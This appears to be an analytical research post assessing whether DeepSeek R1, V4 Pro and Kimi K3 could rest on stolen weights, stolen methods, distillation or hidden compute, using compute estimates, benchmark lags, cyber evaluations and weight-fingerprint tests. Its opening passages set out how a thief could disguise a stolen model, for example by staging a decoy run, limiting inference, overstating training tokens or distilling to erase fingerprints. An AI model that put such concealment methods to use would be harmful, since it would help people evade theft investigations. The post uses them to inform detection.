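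Staging the whole run would cost $100 million to $210 million at the earlier prices, as much as the theft saved on the final training run. The thief would still save on experiments, which cost perhaps 3 to 9 times as much as the run, so the disguise would use up only 10 to 25 percent of the total saving. A sensible thief would use the compute to train the stolen model further rather than to train a model it meant to throw away. A company with a tenth of the chips could not stage the whole run in 100 days, so perfect disguises are mostly available to developers that could have trained such a model anyway.

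The thief could delay the release or release a weakened version, in either case to make the stolen model look like one it could have built. At a third of the victim's efficiency, the thief's usual training run is equivalent to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the victim's recipe, a thirtieth of what the victim used. By the logarithmic rule, that is a difference of 0.57 units, or about a year of frontier progress. After a year's delay the release would look ordinary, but training costs fall fourfold each year, so three-quarters of the saving would be gone.

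The thief could avoid the wait by selling a weakened version of the model and using the full one in private. By Ord's rule of thumb, limiting the model to a hundredth of its usual inference on each task is like cutting its pretraining 25-fold, which is close to the thirtyfold difference the thief has to hide. Limiting inference works less well on questions that need little reasoning, where the model would still seem too good for its claimed compute. An investigator should therefore test factual knowledge and quick answers as well as long problems.

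Hiding method theft is even easier. A thief whose m has tripled can claim to have used three times as much training compute as it did, for example by overstating the number of training tokens, so that its efficiency seems unchanged. Outsiders could catch the lie only if the thief's known chips were too few for the claimed run. The thief could also publish the stolen technique as its own discovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights, such as a subtle training trick, leave no obvious sign outsiders could detect, so the thief may not have to hide anything.

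Heuer distinguishes an unproven explanation from a disproved one, which matters when investigators find no sign of theft. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives the example of India's nuclear tests in 1998. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon, but there was little reason to expect one if India was hiding its preparations. Similarly, an ordinary multiplier and a plausible training report are about as likely from a careful thief as from an honest developer, so they barely lower the probability of theft.

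If the thief publishes the model, the victim can still compare its parameters with those of the original, whichever of these disguises the thief used. The match would probably survive 10²⁵ FLOP of further training, which is about 4 trillion tokens for a model with 400 billion active parameters. Zhang and Goldstein found strong matches after training runs of that order. To remove the match, the thief would have to train a new model from random weights on text generated by the stolen model. That would take another 10²⁶ FLOP at the victim's efficiency, assuming distillation doesn't reduce the compute needed.

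## DeepSeek and Kimi K3 tested against the predictions

Two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 (released in January 2025) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (released in July 2026), have seemed too good for the compute behind them. Weight theft is a poor explanation for either model. Stolen methods could have contributed to both, but they aren't needed to explain how well either one performs.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run

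DeepSeek built R1 on top of its model V3, so most of R1's compute went into V3. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives these figures for the final training run:

- 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips;
- 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster;
- 14.8 trillion training tokens;
- 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion;
- a cost of $5.576 million, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

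DeepSeek's reported figures are consistent with each other. At six operations per active parameter per token, training would take 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 × 10²⁴. Each chip would have had to sustain about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is a third of the H800's peak and near the top of the range that Denain and Wu consider normal. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could not confirm the chip count, but calculated that DeepSeek's training methods would allow the reported efficiency on that hardware.

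The $5.6 million is the rental price of one successful run. DeepSeek says this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. If the final run took 9.6 to 22.6 percent of DeepSeek's R&D compute spending, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, that spending would total $25 million to $58 million. The $5.6 million also excludes the cost of turning V3 into R1. Epoch AI estimates R1's total compute at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies that this step used about 15 percent of it.

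### R1 compared with o1

Epoch AI gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's o1, ten times its figure for R1, which followed o1 within months. The estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for post-training. R1 came close to OpenAI's models on some benchmarks, so on those it seemed roughly ten times as efficient.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the comparison. These models have similar scores on the Epoch index:

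| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.6 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 139.4 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |

R1 appears to be 88 times as efficient as Grok 3 but only 1.2 times as efficient as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released seven months after R1. Epoch AI is much more confident in its estimate for gpt-oss-120b than in its estimate for o1. R1 was early, but at least two other companies could soon achieve similar efficiency.

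### Which explanations survive for R1

The evidence weakens the weight theft explanation the most. A stolen model would have no training run behind it, and the thief's later models should fall back to its usual efficiency. DeepSeek described a plausible training run, and its later models continued to score well. R1's May 2025 update scored 141.8, V3.1 dipped to 138.5, and V3.2 reached 144.6 in December. The dip corresponds to only about a factor of 2 in efficiency, far less than the drop that should follow a stolen frontier model.

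The University of Virginia also considered weight theft unlikely because of the lack of secondary indicators, though it had no way to determine whether a theft had happened. This argument is weak because the university also thought that probably only the victim would notice such a theft. Outsiders would then see few indicators either way.

Hidden chips could explain part of R1's efficiency but hardly all of it. Pretraining a model with 37 billion active parameters using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken about 180 trillion tokens, twelve times what DeepSeek reported. Tripling the reported compute would have taken about 45 trillion tokens, which is easier to believe. DeepSeek could also have used uncounted chips for experiments, which leave no trace in the published model.

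The university found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded export controls, but it considered it hard to infer from a finished model what hardware had trained it. Investigators could buy H800s, rewrite DeepSeek's low-level code and look for the roughly 45-fold training speed-up that the university says DeepSeek claimed. This would be slow and expensive, and would only show that the claimed method works. Simulations would be cheaper but inconclusive. The university therefore suggests looking at power consumption, materials and staffing. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 2,048 H800s draw about 3 megawatts. A cluster ten times as large would draw about 29 megawatts and be much harder to hide, unless DeepSeek had rented the extra chips in several places.

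The university inferred from incentives that DeepSeek had probably used distillation, since the alternative was expensive training on human preferences. It proposed testing this by distilling various models into fresh ones and looking for the linguistic traces each teacher leaves, but doubted that anyone could ever be certain. The dates in the US agencies' advisory showed that most of the alleged source models came out too late for the original R1. They could have contributed to the May update, which gained 2.4 points with no increase in listed compute.

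Stolen methods are the hardest explanation to assess. The university knew of no straightforward way to test whether a company uses stolen development stages, and pointed out that many proprietary systems build on published academic ideas. DeepSeek has also published important techniques of its own. Epoch AI names MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for earlier text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Others can use these publications to check that the techniques work, but not to establish who thought of them first.

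The tenfold advantage over o1 would count slightly against DeepSeek having stolen OpenAI's methods, because a thief can be at most as efficient as its victim. But OpenAI may have had better methods by late 2024 than those it used for GPT-4o, and the advantage may not be real. If o1 took a quarter of the compute Epoch AI estimates, the factor falls to 2.5, which distillation or a few good ideas could explain. OpenAI could settle the size of the gap by disclosing o1's training compute. If a large gap remained, finding out whether DeepSeek stole its methods or developed them itself would require its internal research records or evidence of a break-in.

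### How much compute Kimi K3 used

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3* model card). Its predecessor, K2, had 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2*, 2025). K2 therefore took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. Epoch AI lists 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2 Thinking, the reasoning model that followed in November 2025.

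The compute behind K3 depends on its token count, so the table below shows results for three possible values. The chip counts use the earlier assumptions for H100s. The last column is an estimate of how much Moonshot's efficiency multiplier would have had to rise since K2 Thinking to account for K3's score on the Epoch index. K3's preliminary score is 155.5, compared with 145.1 for K2 Thinking. That gain corresponds to about 14 times the effective compute under the conversion used earlier.

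| Assumed training tokens | Pretraining compute | H100s for 100 days | Rise in the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion, as for K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,800 | 6 times |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5,400 | 3 times |
| 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9,000 | 2 times |

These figures leave out K3's post-training. If post-training added 40 percent to the total, as Epoch AI's figure implies for K2 Thinking, every entry in the last column would fall by almost a third.

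K3 came out a little over eight months after K2 Thinking. If efficiency improves 3- to 6-fold a year, it would rise 2.1 to 3.4 times in that period. That is enough to explain K3 if it was trained on 30 trillion tokens or more. If it was trained on only 15.5 trillion, Moonshot would have needed something extra, such as distillation, stolen methods or AI-assisted research at Anthropic's pace.

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports a gain of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over K2, released a year earlier. This is less than even the older estimate of progress, which is threefold a year. The reported gain is therefore no reason to suspect that Moonshot used stolen methods, although a company hiding them might understate its gain.

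Some of the gain also comes from methods with a visible history. Moonshot had trained smaller models, called Kimi Linear, to test the attention mechanism that K3 uses in most of its layers. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) traces this mechanism through two earlier designs, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. Kimi Linear already used three layers of the new attention for each layer of the older kind, the same ratio as K3. A second change, which lets each layer draw directly on the output of much earlier ones, makes training about 1.25 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, the other changes must account for the remaining factor of 2.

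K3 also borrows openly from DeepSeek. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, reports that K3 uses MLA from DeepSeek-V2 and builds on V3's way of spreading work among experts. A developer that had stolen a finished design could have skipped many of the trials needed to develop such a design. However, the public record covers architecture and contains much less about data recipes and reinforcement learning, where stolen know-how could matter just as much.

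### Whether K3 closed the gap

A week before K3's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis called Chinese companies "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3* reports that some researchers took K3 as a challenge to that view. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that a small company with good judgment could greatly reduce the compute a frontier model needs. Her colleague Michiel Bakker thought distillation alone could not explain the results. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, credited Moonshot's research but added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad.

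Moonshot itself claimed less, saying that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The selection favoured K3's strengths. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology or very long texts.

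The Epoch index covers a different mix of benchmarks and gives more weight to difficult ones. scaling01 used Epoch AI's and Moonshot's results to calculate a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on this index. At that rate, a Chinese developer starting from K2 Thinking's score would have reached 154.7 by K3's release date. K3 is almost exactly on trend, so a single theft that suddenly lifted Moonshot's capability would be a poor explanation for its gain.

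Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, was more impressed. He estimated that the gap between Chinese and American models had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5, and thought distillation had contributed little. In his view, Moonshot had got better at scaling up known techniques, partly because Chinese companies have fewer users to serve and can put more of their compute into training. He also reported hearing that these companies had obtained substantial training compute by getting around export controls.

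Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after the launch because it lacked the compute to serve everyone. Any uncounted chips were apparently not available for inference, though Moonshot could have rented them just for the training run.

Any hidden compute would also have to be consistent with K3's published architecture, and pretraining K3 with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 160 trillion tokens. The more plausible values in the table give K3 perhaps a fifth of the compute of an American model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If K3 trailed that model by five months, ordinary progress would explain a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 of the compute gap, leaving a factor of 2.5 to 3.4 unexplained. Distillation or stolen methods could explain the rest. However, the American models with scores closest to K3's are GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which may have used more or less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

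### The cyber tests

A week after K3's launch, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint evaluation of its hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The tests included ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's software for running web code into working attacks, and "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

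| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, so the low scores reflect a lack of ability. The institutes ran only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone.

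The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason for the gap. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a company collecting Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill. K3 could then match American models in ordinary programming but not in writing exploits. The institutes switched off these safeguards when they tested the American models, so the tests showed abilities that a distiller could not have obtained. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and having access to export-controlled Nvidia GB300 chips.

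The explanation is plausible, but an ordinary lag would also produce weak cyber scores, and the UK institute had already estimated that open models trail by four to seven months in this area. If blocked requests were the main cause, K3 should do relatively well on equally hard subjects that the classifiers don't block, such as mathematics. But scaling01 reports that K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on the difficult FrontierMath benchmark. K3's weakness is therefore not confined to topics that Anthropic blocks, and the cyber result adds little to the case for distillation.

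K3's low hacking score is better evidence against weight theft. The classifiers that block hacking requests run alongside the model, so someone who stole only the weights would not have to use them. A copy of one of the strongest American models should therefore have scored close to the original with its safeguards off, but K3 scored less than half as high. K3 could still be a copy of a weaker model, or a thief could have deliberately removed its hacking ability before publishing it, but there is no particular evidence for either.

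### The 37 days between Fable 5 and K3

The US agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to train K3, but by scaling01's count, Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3. Pretraining K3 in that time would have taken between 7,600 and 24,000 H100s, depending on the token count, and left no time for post-training. Epoch AI notes that companies use a model's R&D compute several months before its release, so Moonshot had probably used most of K3's compute before anyone outside Anthropic could use Fable 5.

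Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in late post-training, because fine-tuning K3 on 10 billion tokens takes only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or less than two days on 100 H100s. It could also have used Fable 5 to grade K3's attempts at tasks. But genaiassembling's summary of the technical report describes a longer process, in which Moonshot trained nine teacher models of its own, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into K3. Fable 5's answers could have improved the last rounds of this process but could hardly have supplied all of it. Answers from earlier Claude models, which Moonshot had months to collect, could have contributed more.

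The 37 days limit only what Moonshot could have learned through Fable 5's public service. A thief inside Anthropic's network could have started earlier, since Anthropic's staff had access to the related model Mythos Preview from 24 February, almost five months before K3's release. That would have been enough time for a stolen post-training method to reach K3, but probably not a stolen pretraining method, because the earlier example allowed six months from theft to finished model.

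Independent work, distillation and uncounted compute therefore all remain plausible contributors to K3, and stolen methods remain possible. A reliable count of K3's training tokens and a figure for its reinforcement learning compute would show how much efficiency is left to explain. If K3 trained on 30 trillion tokens or more, there is probably very little.

### Eight months, five months or two

K3 is five months behind on the Epoch index, within the 4 to 14 months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023. The average lag is seven months, and at the usual pace of frontier progress, the two-month difference is worth less than a factor of 2 in effective compute. Neither a theft nor a breakthrough is needed to explain a difference that small.

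Estimates of the current lag vary with the benchmarks. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind, at the level of GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

| Estimate | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months |
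| scaling01, Epoch index, nearest US models | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Epoch index, trend lines | Kimi K3 | 6.1 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index, nearest US models | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | Kimi K3 | 2.9 months |

CAISI's method resembles the one behind the Epoch index. CAISI applied it to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and weighted cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning equally. V4 Pro nearly matched the best American model in mathematics. It fell well behind on a private software test (44 percent, compared with 78 for GPT-5.5) and on a mostly unpublished set of abstract puzzles (46 percent, compared with 79).

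The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticises CAISI's picture of a widening gap. It suggests that the agency probably has a political agenda and points out that the gap is fairly constant on the Artificial Analysis index. To guard against bias, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. But outsiders cannot repeat the private tests. The equal weighting also matters, because the detailed comparison contains only one cyber benchmark and one abstract reasoning benchmark, and V4 Pro is weak on both. If the overall score uses the same nine benchmarks, these two make up 40 percent of it.

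Some people in Washington believe the gap is widening, and Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, whom it describes as the chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), as saying that it may be growing.

V4 Pro's apparent efficiency depends heavily on whether its lag behind the frontier is taken as two months or eight. Six months of frontier progress equals about a fivefold gain in effective compute, more than the threefold gain in the earlier example of stolen methods. An investigator who relied on DeepSeek's benchmarks could find a suspicious multiplier that mostly disappears on CAISI's.

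V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters. If DeepSeek trained it on 30 trillion tokens, pretraining took 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 7.5 times less than Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. Eight months of progress at 3- to 6-fold a year would explain a factor of 2.1 to 3.3. The remaining factor of 2.3 to 3.6 could come from distillation, stolen methods, DeepSeek's own research or an error in the figure for GPT-5. Firm compute figures for both models would show whether any gap remains.

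V4 Pro's uneven scores are about equally consistent with distillation and with honest training aimed at well-known benchmarks. They are less consistent with copied weights, because a stolen model should keep the original's performance on both public and private tests.

Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025. scaling01 considered whether this might mark the start of large-scale distillation, but thought the estimate was weak because catching up is easier than leading and the index favours skills that reinforcement learning can improve. The comparison also used the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, which may have been lucky.

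American models improved faster than Chinese ones on the Epoch index. In July, scaling01's trend lines showed Anthropic gaining 18 to 25 points a year, depending on whether they included Mythos Preview, and Moonshot gaining 13.8. If Moonshot had lasting access to Anthropic's methods and its compute were growing as quickly as Anthropic's, it should have kept pace. Its slower progress is mild evidence against such access, but a chip shortage would have the same effect.

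### What open weights leave untested

DeepSeek and Moonshot published the weights of R1, V4 Pro and K3, so any American company that suspected copying could compare the parameters with those of its own models, including unreleased ones. The fingerprint tests described earlier would probably detect a copy even after extensive further training. A company that found a match would have had good reasons to announce it, and none appears to have done so. The lack of an announcement is stronger evidence against weight theft than anything in either developer's compute record, although outsiders cannot know which companies ran the tests.

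A developer that had stolen a model would have good reason not to publish its weights. If it offered the model only through an API, as Alibaba has usually done with its largest models, the victim would have only the less reliable tests based on the model's answers. If it used the model only internally, the victim would have nothing to test. R1 and K3 have published weights, so they are among the models least likely to contain stolen weights, and clearing them is little evidence about models whose weights developers keep secret.
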